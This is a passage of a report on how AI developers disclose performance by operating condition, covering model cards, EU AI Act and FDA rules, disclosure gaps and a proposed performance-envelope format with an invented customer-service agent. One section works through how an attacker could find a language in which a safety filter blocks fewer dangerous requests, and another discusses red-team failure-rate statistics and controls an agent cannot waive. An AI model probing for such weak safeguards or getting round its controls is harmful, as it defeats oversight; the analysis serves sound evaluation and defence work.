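A card has nine sections, including intended use, training data and ethics. The two most relevant here are "factors" and "quantitative analyses". Factors are what this report calls operating conditions. Mitchell and colleagues sort them into three kinds: groups of people, instruments such as cameras and microphones, and environments such as poor light or humid air. The developer lists the factors that could plausibly change performance, states which it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. The card gives results for each tested factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

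For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues suggest reporting four error rates, including 100% minus user's accuracy and 100% minus producer's accuracy. They also want developers to state the threshold used for each figure. Ideally, readers of a digital model card could adjust the threshold and see how the error rates change.

Their first example is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that might matter. It reports results only by gender and age, because the public dataset had no labels for the other six, but readers can see which conditions are missing.

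The second example covers two versions of a system that scores how toxic a comment is. The early version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. A card for the early version would have misled users of the later one, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. It doubts that cards can soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits as well. Developers seldom followed the proposal closely. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the proposal and published model cards.

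### European rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, mainly according to their intended purpose. One high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The other covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An assistant that drafts emails is not in either category.

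*Article 13* of the EU AI Act currently requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give customers instructions for use. These instructions must include the level of accuracy customers can expect, the metrics used, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. Suppliers must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". *Article 15* repeats that suppliers must declare accuracy in the instructions, and requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum.

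On a plain reading, a supplier could comply by giving one overall accuracy figure and describing what lowers it. Suppose a hiring tool checks whether applicants meet a job's stated requirements. It is right about 97% of typed applications and 77% of scanned ones, and 15% of the test applications were scanned, so its overall accuracy is 94%. The instructions might read "94% accurate; accuracy may be lower on scanned documents". An employer who receives equal numbers of typed and scanned applications should expect 87%, but could not work that out from the instructions. Even if the supplier also disclosed the 15% share, the employer could work out only that accuracy is between 60% and 94% on scans, and between 80% and 94% on its own mix of applications.

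The word "known" may also weaken the requirement. The clause on accuracy covers circumstances that are "known and foreseeable", while the next clause, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, covers those that are "known or foreseeable". Read literally, "known and foreseeable" would excuse a supplier from describing a weakness it had never tested for. Regulators and courts may well read the phrase more broadly, but a cautious supplier still has some reason not to test for weaknesses.

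The Act requires more in the technical documentation, which a supplier prepares for the authorities and does not have to publish. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the overall accuracy and the "degrees of accuracy" for the specific people or groups on whom the supplier intends the system to be used. The supplier must also include test logs, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. An authority could use detailed logs to calculate accuracy under conditions the supplier never reported, if the logs recorded those conditions. These requirements apply only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and the supplier must give separate figures for groups of people, not for conditions such as document quality or lighting.

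None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show suppliers how to comply were late.

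A system that is on the market before its start date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design and never have to declare its accuracy. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Omnibus also removes an obstacle to testing by group. In the fairness study described earlier, privacy rules often kept teams from learning which users belonged to which group. The AI Act already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI. It also lets suppliers prepare by using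 the permission before the high-risk rules begin. Smaller companies can submit simplified documentation, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, many of the substantive requirements remain unchanged.

The biggest open question is when group results are "appropriate". The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these articles, which could settle it. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a general answer is difficult because the systems differ too much in technology and use for one set of criteria to be both general and useful. It recommends a common principle for choosing an adequate level of accuracy, with more detailed guidance for each area of risk. This approach seems sensible for operating conditions too. A regulator could hardly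 list the conditions that matter for every kind of AI, but it could require hiring tools to report results by document type and language.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA comes closer to asking for a model card by name. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains an example model card and an example of how to include one in a 510(k) summary, a public document about a device that its maker has shown to be equivalent to one already on sale. The draft recommends that makers analyze performance in subgroups of patients as well as overall, and that they describe the device's performance and limits to users in the labelling. A hospital could then check whether a scan-reading tool had been accurate for patients like its own.

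But each page of the draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and even the final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have finished it. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority documents. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

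The agency has moved faster on updates. In December 2024 it finalized its guidance on changes that a maker plans in advance. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced that one in August 2025. The FDA (2026) is still gathering opinions on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards, through a discussion paper it published in August 2026.

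Nonbinding guidance can still influence companies, because one that ignores it has to persuade the agency in some other way. But it gives hospitals no right to see subgroup results.

### Voluntary norms for general-purpose models

The models behind most chatbots and agents come under a different part of the AI Act, which already applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2025 as the start of the obligations for general-purpose models and August 2026 as the start of their enforcement. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it evaluate those models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and send a report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. They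 publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code does not require developers to report accuracy by language, task length or other everyday conditions.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on running automated benchmarks for language models, which recommends that evaluators estimate uncertainty, share details of how they ran the test and limit their claims to what the test supports. A second NIST report, from February, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A model that answers 90 of 100 benchmark questions correctly has an accuracy of exactly 90% on those questions. If they are a random sample of a wider set, its estimated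 accuracy on that set is 90%, with a margin of error of about ±6 points. Both documents are voluntary, and they focus more on making a reported figure sound than on requiring separate figures for each condition.

Evaluation Cards are the most thorough attempt to decide what a report should contain. To develop them, Reuel and colleagues began with 748 papers and selected 52 that proposed ways to evaluate AI or report the results. They extracted 730 recommendations and organized them by stage, from designing a test to publishing and maintaining it. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to help decide how to present the information.

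Reuel and colleagues designed the cards as a "permissive reporting standard". Nobody has to fill in every field, and the cards give no grades, but readers can see which fields are blank. Software fills in much of each card from existing databases, because earlier checklists took too much work and few people adopted them. Policy staff told the researchers that they had little time to piece together technical details, so a summary view describes each gap in plain language, for example by noting that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

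The cards have a place for results by condition but do not require them. They can divide each benchmark's results into "splits", such as algebra within a mathematics test or Python within a programming test. The benchmark's makers choose the splits, so a buyer who wants to know about performance on scanned documents or long tasks will find a figure only if a benchmark separates them.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Results by condition? | Main readers |
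|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Voluntary | Yes, for each factor and for combinations | The public |
| AI Act, instructions for use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overall accuracy and a description of what affects it; groups of people "when appropriate" | Customers |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Same dates | Yes for groups of people, where applicable | Authorities |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, nonbinding | Recommended for patient subgroups | The FDA, device users |
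| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Not for everyday conditions | AI Office, with a public summary |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Not required | Evaluators |
| Evaluation Cards | Voluntary | Optional, by benchmark split | The public |

### What the published record contains

The easiest conditions to disclose are the settings of the test itself, since the person who ran it must have known them. Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results included a few of these, including temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and maximum answer length. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits placed on each run.

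| What they checked | Share |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Results missing the maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Results missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results missing the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

In 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, outside evaluators reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers reported 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues may have missed some disclosures because they gathered their data from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers. A setting that a developer mentions only in a footnote to a long report could be missing from their database. But most readers would get little use from a setting disclosed so far from the score it applies to.

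Missing settings matter because results often conflict. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organization, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold Reuel and colleagues set. Chance could explain some of these differences, since the threshold does not account for sampling error. Different settings probably explain others, but readers cannot tell which if nobody published the settings.

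Outside checks are also scarcer for agent benchmarks, where operating conditions affect scores most. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. An agent's score depends on its harness, tools and budget, so developers need to explain it more fully than a score on a multiple-choice test.

Some of the gap comes from the benchmarks. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research finding that over 80% of benchmarks report only whether answers exactly match the key, and that fewer than 20% of studies test whether differences are statistically significant. They argue that a public body deciding whether to use an agent needs to know at least its cost and fairness as well as its success rate. Costs can vary by orders of magnitude between agents. If a benchmark records none of this, developers who run it must do extra work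 to report it.

Developers also score poorly on broader measures of openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised the indicators. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release, information that buyers would need for exposure weights.

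Some of the results in earlier sections show that good disclosure is possible. Among outside testers, ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores with the software that produced each one, and the UK's AI Security Institute stated that its hacking tests ran with safeguards off and no defenders. Waymo, a developer, publishes its mileage and crash rates city by city, so anyone can recalculate the average for a different mix of cities. It had fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in all five cities. A company whose product did worse than people in one city would have had less reason to publish the table, so voluntary breakdowns probably make the industry look better than it is.

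### Reasons for saying less

The simplest reason is that testing takes time. Testing 12 levels of three conditions with 200 tests each could take an expert 200 hours of grading, as calculated earlier, and the work recurs with each release. This is a fair objection to demanding new tests for every imaginable condition, but a weak one to publishing results that already exist. A developer that has run a benchmark in 29 languages, for example, already has the score for each language that it needs to calculate an average. Reporting the test settings takes even less work, since software can copy them from the test records.

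Protecting trade secrets is another reason to withhold information. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies would not reveal proprietary training methods and might be able to give only basic facts about training data. Accuracy by condition reveals less, because a rival who learns that a system reads 77% of scanned applications correctly does not learn how to build it, and could have found the figure by buying access and testing the system. Shares of use are more sensitive because they can show which customers a company depends on, so there is a stronger case for rounding them or having an auditor check them.

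Companies may also worry about liability. A table showing 60% accuracy in Yoruba is evidence that the developer knew of the weakness, and a customer harmed by an error could use it in court. But publishing the table lets the developer show that it gave a warning, and a table kept private may still have to be handed over in a lawsuit. It would be worse if fear of liability discouraged testing, because a company cannot disclose results it does not have. Rules that require developers to report a result, as the AI Act's documentation requirements do for groups of people, avoid this problem better than rules that require them to disclose only known weaknesses.

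Competition may also discourage disclosure. If one developer lists its product's weak conditions and its rivals publish only averages, that product looks worse, even if it is better under every condition. Mitchell and colleagues hoped buyers would reward fuller model cards because such cards make it easier to choose the right model. That could happen where buyers are experts who treat a missing figure as a bad sign. Other buyers may not know there was anything to report, and for them a rule that binds all developers equally would work better.

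The strongest argument for withholding results by operating condition is security. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in 19 languages but only 60% in a twentieth. Publishing the breakdown would tell attackers which language to use, but keeping it secret would not delay them for long. An attacker who tried three requests in each language would send 60 in all and have a 78% chance of getting at least one past the filter in the weak language. Secrecy helps more if the company suspends accounts after a few blocked requests or can fix the weakness quickly.

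This argument applies to far fewer results than it might seem to. Knowing that an assistant summarizes long contracts badly hardly helps an attacker. Knowing that an invoice reader misreads handwritten totals might help a fraudster, but it would also help an accountant decide which invoices to check by hand. A developer could reasonably withhold the conditions under which its safeguards fail and still publish those under which its product is inaccurate.

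A developer could also show the sensitive results to a regulator. The EU's code of practice already provides for a full report to the AI Office and a shorter one for the public. The Omnibus lets the Office demand access to certain AI systems, including some built by the developers of general-purpose models, and appoint independent experts to help it. Companies that answer its requests with incorrect or misleading information face fines, a safeguard that voluntary model cards lack. The Office must also protect business secrets when it publishes its decisions.

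However, a regulator's file does not help an employer choose a hiring tool. Suppliers can give customers the breakdown under a confidentiality agreement, and large customers can insist on seeing it before they sign. Small firms have less bargaining power, and the applicants the tool assesses have none. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people affected by a model to be able to use its model card to seek a remedy. An applicant with a scanned CV could do that only if the tool's performance figure for scanned documents were public.

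## What would a useful performance-envelope report contain?

Aviation has long had a standard way to state an aircraft's limits, the flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. Test pilots extend the envelope in small steps, and the flight manual lists the limits before any customer takes off. The aircraft might also fly safely beyond these limits, but nobody has demonstrated it.

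A performance envelope for an AI system is the set of conditions under which someone has measured its performance and found it adequate, together with the measured performance in each. It can be narrower than an operational design domain, which covers the conditions the maker intends the system to operate in, because some of those conditions may not have been tested.

Zhu and colleagues compare agent scores to wind-tunnel measurements of wings, which hold for the airflow tested but not necessarily for others. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure and evidence as well as an envelope. "Adequate" means little until the evaluator has decided what counts as a failure, which can include reaching the right outcome in an unacceptable way, such as by exposing private data.

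### Four stages of map validation

The closest working model in remote sensing is a scale of four validation stages that CEOS uses to rate satellite products. Tyukavina and colleagues apply it to land cover maps as follows:

1. The mapmaker checks a small sample, which need not be a probability sample or cover the map's whole period. This gives a first idea of where the errors are.
2. The mapmaker checks a probability sample, typically of more than 30 locations, and publishes the method and results in a peer-reviewed journal. Parts of the work may still fall short of good practice or lack detail.
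3. The assessment follows good practice throughout and includes standard errors for overall accuracy and for each class.
4. The mapmaker updates the assessment for every new version or added year.

A map can skip stages, and Tyukavina and colleagues advise makers of new maps to aim straight for stage 3, then for stage 4 if they update the map. On this scale, a benchmark score based on questions chosen for convenience would be at stage 1, however many questions there were, because those questions are not a probability sample of real use.

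The protocol also has three tables of items that mapmakers should report. Most of them have an obvious equivalent in AI evaluation.

| | For a map | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sampling unit, population and its size, method of selection, strata, reasons for the sample size | Type of request or task, logs or test set it came from, method of selection, tests per condition |
| Labelling | Image sources and dates, interpreters' training, labelling rules, independence from the map, quality checks | Graders or AI judge, scoring guide, independence from the developer, disagreements |
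| Analysis | Error matrix in shares of area, overall, user's and producer's accuracy, standard errors, formulas | Results and intervals per condition, kinds of error, weights, formulas |

Tyukavina and colleagues also ask mapmakers to publish the reference label of every sampled unit, so that users can check the labels and report poor ones to the mapmaker or the journal. They allow an exception for reference data meant to test several producers' maps, because producers could train on the published labels. In that case, the mapmaker should prominently state why the labels are withheld and publish other evidence of their quality, such as how often interpreters agreed. AI evaluators who keep test questions secret to prevent training on them could do the same.

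Practice still falls short of the protocol. Of the 12 well-known global maps it rates, two are at stage 4, five are at stage 3 (one of which reaches stage 4 for forest only), two are between stages 2 and 3, and three are at stage 2. All the validation data are clearly public for only three of the 12, and neither stage 4 map is among them. One map's published validation gives almost nothing beyond an overall accuracy figure. The ratings are also lenient in places, since one map is at stage 3 without a probability sample, which even stage 2 requires. A clear standard has helped, because most recent global maps now reach stage 3, but nearly 20 years after the first protocol many others do not.

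### Assembling a report for AI

Published proposals already contain most of what an AI version would need. The list below combines them.

1. **System version and boundary.** Zhu and colleagues ask for the version of every component, and for a statement of which components belong to the product under test.
2. **Success and the level required.** Pan and colleagues call for a definition of failure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, suggests thresholds an agent must meet before release.
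3. **Conditions tested.** The same survey recommends describing the test scenarios, including the design domain and the kinds of stress applied.
4. **Sampling.** Tyukavina and colleagues' first table covers this.
5. **Result and interval for each condition.** *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* asks for 95% intervals with results split by type of scenario, and for a graph of success against task length.
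6. **Weights behind any average.** Gans's deployment-weighted score requires these.
7. **Quality of the answer key.** Tyukavina and colleagues' second table covers human graders, and Epstein's eight-item statement covers AI judges.
8. **Conditions not tested.** Mitchell and colleagues' model cards list the factors that might matter beside those the developer tested.
9. **Expiry.** Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that documents governing AI systems should state when they stop being valid.

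Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person. This rewards sensible caution, but an agent that handed over every request could score 100%, so a report should count handovers separately.

### An invented customer-service agent

Suppose a developer sells an agent that answers customers' messages. Everything in the next two tables is invented.

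| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent 3.2, including its model, instructions and refund tool |
| Success | The right answer or action, within the refund policy, with handover to staff switched off |
| Level required | 85%, with the whole 95% interval above it |
| Sampling | 200 random requests for each tested condition, from September's logs |
| Weights | Each condition's share of September's requests |
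| Answer key | Two trained graders per request, who disagreed on 6% and settled those together |
| Not tested | Spanish |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the model, instructions, refund tool or refund policy changes |

| Condition | Share of requests | Tests | Success | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions in English | 60% | 200 | 97% ± 2 | Adequate |
| Refunds in English | 25% | 200 | 92% ± 4 | Adequate |
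| Billing disputes in English | 10% | 200 | 62% ± 7 | Inadequate |
| Any request in Spanish | 5% | 0 | – | Untested |

The weighted average of the three tested conditions is 92%, which is what a typical product page would advertise.

A subscription company is thinking of buying the agent. Order questions make up 30% of its requests, refunds 20%, billing disputes 35% and requests in Spanish 15%. If the agent handled everything, it would succeed on 69% to 84% of requests, depending on how well it works in Spanish, and fail on 158 to 308 per 1,000. If the company gave it only order questions and refunds in English, it would handle half the requests with 95% success, or 25 failures per 1,000 requests received. The company could then decide whether the agent is worth its price for half the work.

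A buyer could not make any of these calculations from the 92% average. A buyer who relied on it might use the agent for everything, or reject it after a disappointing trial on disputes. Even the breakdown is a good guide only if the company's refund requests are about as hard as those in the developer's logs, so a short trial on the company's own requests would be sensible.

### Adequate, inadequate and untested

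Reports often fail to distinguish these three statuses. In the example, an average over the tested conditions combines the first two and omits Spanish with no sign that it is missing.

The buyer should respond differently to each status. Billing disputes need a better agent or human staff, and Spanish requests need testing. Grading 200 Spanish requests at 15 minutes each would take one person 50 hours. Spanish could be the agent's best condition or its worst. Until someone tests it, Spanish is outside the envelope, but the developer has no grounds for saying that the agent fails there.

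A few tests may not show whether a condition belongs inside the envelope. If the agent succeeded on 18 of 20 Spanish requests, its measured success rate would be 90%, with a margin of about ±13 points. The report should include that result but keep Spanish outside the envelope, because the interval extends well below 85%.

Results with no failures are especially easy to misread. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a form for reporting them when evaluators deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The form includes an upper limit on the failure rate and an effective sample size, which allows for similar answers to the same prompt:

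effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers 100 dangerous prompts ten times each without a failure. If ρ is 0.5, those 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. By the 3/n rule given earlier, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.6%, whereas treating all 1,000 answers as independent would put the limit at 0.3%. When failures are too rare to detect with any practical number of tests, evaluators should state on the form that finding none is not enough evidence, and name the other evidence they rely on.

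### Staying inside the envelope

Stated limits help only if someone acts on them. Pilots can watch their instruments to stay within an aircraft's limits, but an AI system that handles thousands of requests needs software to recognize the ones that fall outside its limits.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a certificate that marks each operating point as inside the envelope, at its boundary or outside, and specifies whether the system should predict, abstain, defer or use a fallback. If the system's predictions or explanations miss the certified standard, the case counts as outside and the system may not make an ordinary prediction. The statistical guarantee assumes that new cases are like those used to set up the certificate. That assumption is most doubtful for unfamiliar cases, where the certificate is most needed.

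Bensalem and colleagues, who described the care robot mentioned earlier, want a yes-or-no check before the agent acts. Software estimates the current state of the world and checks whether it lies within the certified domain. If it does not, or if conditions have degraded, the software restricts the plan or hands over to a person. They admit that a check could be certifiably safe but useless because it blocks every action. They argue for a design and report no experiments. Pan and colleagues want such controls to be independent of the agent, so that the agent cannot waive them.

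The detector's errors also affect how often the agent fails. Suppose the subscription company uses software to send billing disputes and Spanish messages to staff. The software catches all the Spanish messages but only 90% of the disputes, and it wrongly sends staff 5% of the requests the agent could have handled. Of every 1,000 requests, the agent now receives 475 that it is meant to handle and 35 disputes that the software missed. It fails on about 24 of the first group and 13 of the second, so failures rise from 25 to 37. The report should therefore also include the share of disputes the detector catches, which is its producer's accuracy for disputes.

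No detector of this kind can catch a change that doesn't affect the requests. If the company rewrites its refund policy, customers' messages look the same but the agent's old answers become wrong, so staff still need to check a random sample of the agent's work.

### A certificate for business agents

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an "operational envelope" and a "trust certificate". The envelope lists an agent's permitted actions, its subject areas, the safety rules and regulations it must obey, and how independently it may act. For example, a bank's compliance agent might be allowed to flag suspicious payments but not to approve loans.

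The agent then goes through simulated scenarios. A pass rate of at least 95% earns "Approved", and a rate of at least 80% but below 95% earns "Conditional", which requires a person's approval before release. An agent that scores lower is "Rejected", and software blocks its release. The certificate has a time limit and applies to one version of the agent's code, its model and the description of the industry behind the tests. Changing any of these invalidates the certificate.

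These are sensible features, but the envelope mainly defines what the agent is allowed to do, and the verdict depends on a single pass rate. The invented customer-service agent passed 502 of its 600 tests, or 84%, so it would be "Conditional". On their own, order questions would be "Approved", refunds "Conditional" and billing disputes "Rejected". If nine in ten scenarios were order questions and the rest were split evenly between refunds and disputes, the same agent would pass 95% and be "Approved". The certificate includes every scenario's result, so the developer could easily give each condition its own verdict instead.

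Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having a language model write test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and health care in the United States and Vietnam. Their own method gives the model an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, terms and rules. The comparison did not measure whether certified agents fail less often.

| Information given to the model | Regulations covered | Planted faults detected in runs |
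|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented personas and scenario types | 33% | 53% |
| Unstructured text about the industry | 45% | 57% |
| Ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology covered significantly more regulations than the personas, and this result held when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance, and it was no better at detecting faults. The certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage of the relevant regulations, about twice what the best method achieved. However, each set had only 30 scenarios, and a larger set might cover more.

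No agent in the study reached the 95% pass rate required for approval either. Nobody has tested the certificate's expiry and version rules, and Tuan and Sanyal describe the verdict thresholds as illustrative. The same person designed the ontology and the checklist of regulations used to score it, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. They disclose all this. The proposal is useful as a format, but so far a buyer has little reason to treat "Approved" as evidence of safety.

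One example from a Vietnamese bank supports testing by condition. An agent that screened customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A test using only English names would not have revealed the fault.

### When the model changes every few weeks

Models, instructions and tools change often, and each update makes a headline number out of date as quickly as a detailed report. Headline numbers are also usually published without an expiry date. A developer who objects that a detailed report would be out of date within weeks could more usefully ask how much testing each update requires.

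Zietsman draws on DO-330, an aviation standard for qualifying software tools. If neither the tool nor its environment has changed, the tool's qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, using an analysis of the change to determine which parts need new evidence. Validity lapses unless the applicant shows that it should continue.

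Zietsman wants AI documents to list the dates and events that trigger a review, and suggests adding the assumptions they depend on. The example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, whose safety case assumes perfect sensors and cooperative traffic. If either assumption fails, the safety case no longer holds, even though the software is the same. Expiry conditions seem to be rare in AI. None of the 34 documents Zietsman examined, such as standing instructions for agents, had one. The sample is small, and AI models scored it using Zietsman's own scheme. The documents were also not test reports, so the finding shows only that people who write instructions for AI seldom plan for them to go out of date.

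For the customer-service agent, a change to the refund tool would mainly require new refund tests. A new model puts the results for every condition in doubt, but the developer can still start with a quick screen of 50 order questions, which takes 12.5 hours to grade, and repeat the full 200-question test only if at least four fail. This screen would catch a drop in success from 97% to 85% about 95% of the time, and would trigger an unnecessary full test about 6% of the time if nothing had changed. It would miss many smaller drops, so the developer still needs to run a full test at regular intervals.

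Mapmakers save work in a similar way. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a method in which an algorithm picks sample sites where the land has probably changed. Interpreters revisit those sites and a random selection of the others, in case the algorithm missed a change. Tyukavina and colleagues still recommend revisiting every site after a period such as five years.

Sometimes the test changes as well as the system. Zhu and colleagues suggest running the same few systems on both the old and new versions of a benchmark, using the same tasks where possible. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the systems keep the same ranking, the evaluator can present the two versions as one linked series. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the results separately.

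All of this depends on knowing that something has changed. A company that builds on another firm's model may not learn of an update, so a report needs a fixed expiry date as well as a list of events. Buyers can also ask for advance notice, or for the tested version to stay available until the new one has passed its screen.

For a product that changes every week, even screening each version may be too slow. Mapmakers have the same problem with near-real-time maps, such as illegal-logging alerts, which change with each new satellite image. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest assessing all the alerts issued over a period such as a year, rather than the map on a single day. An AI evaluator could likewise grade a random sample of requests from a whole quarter. The buyer would learn how well the service performed under each condition during that quarter. A bad update could still be hidden among good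 ones, so the evaluator should record which version answered each request.
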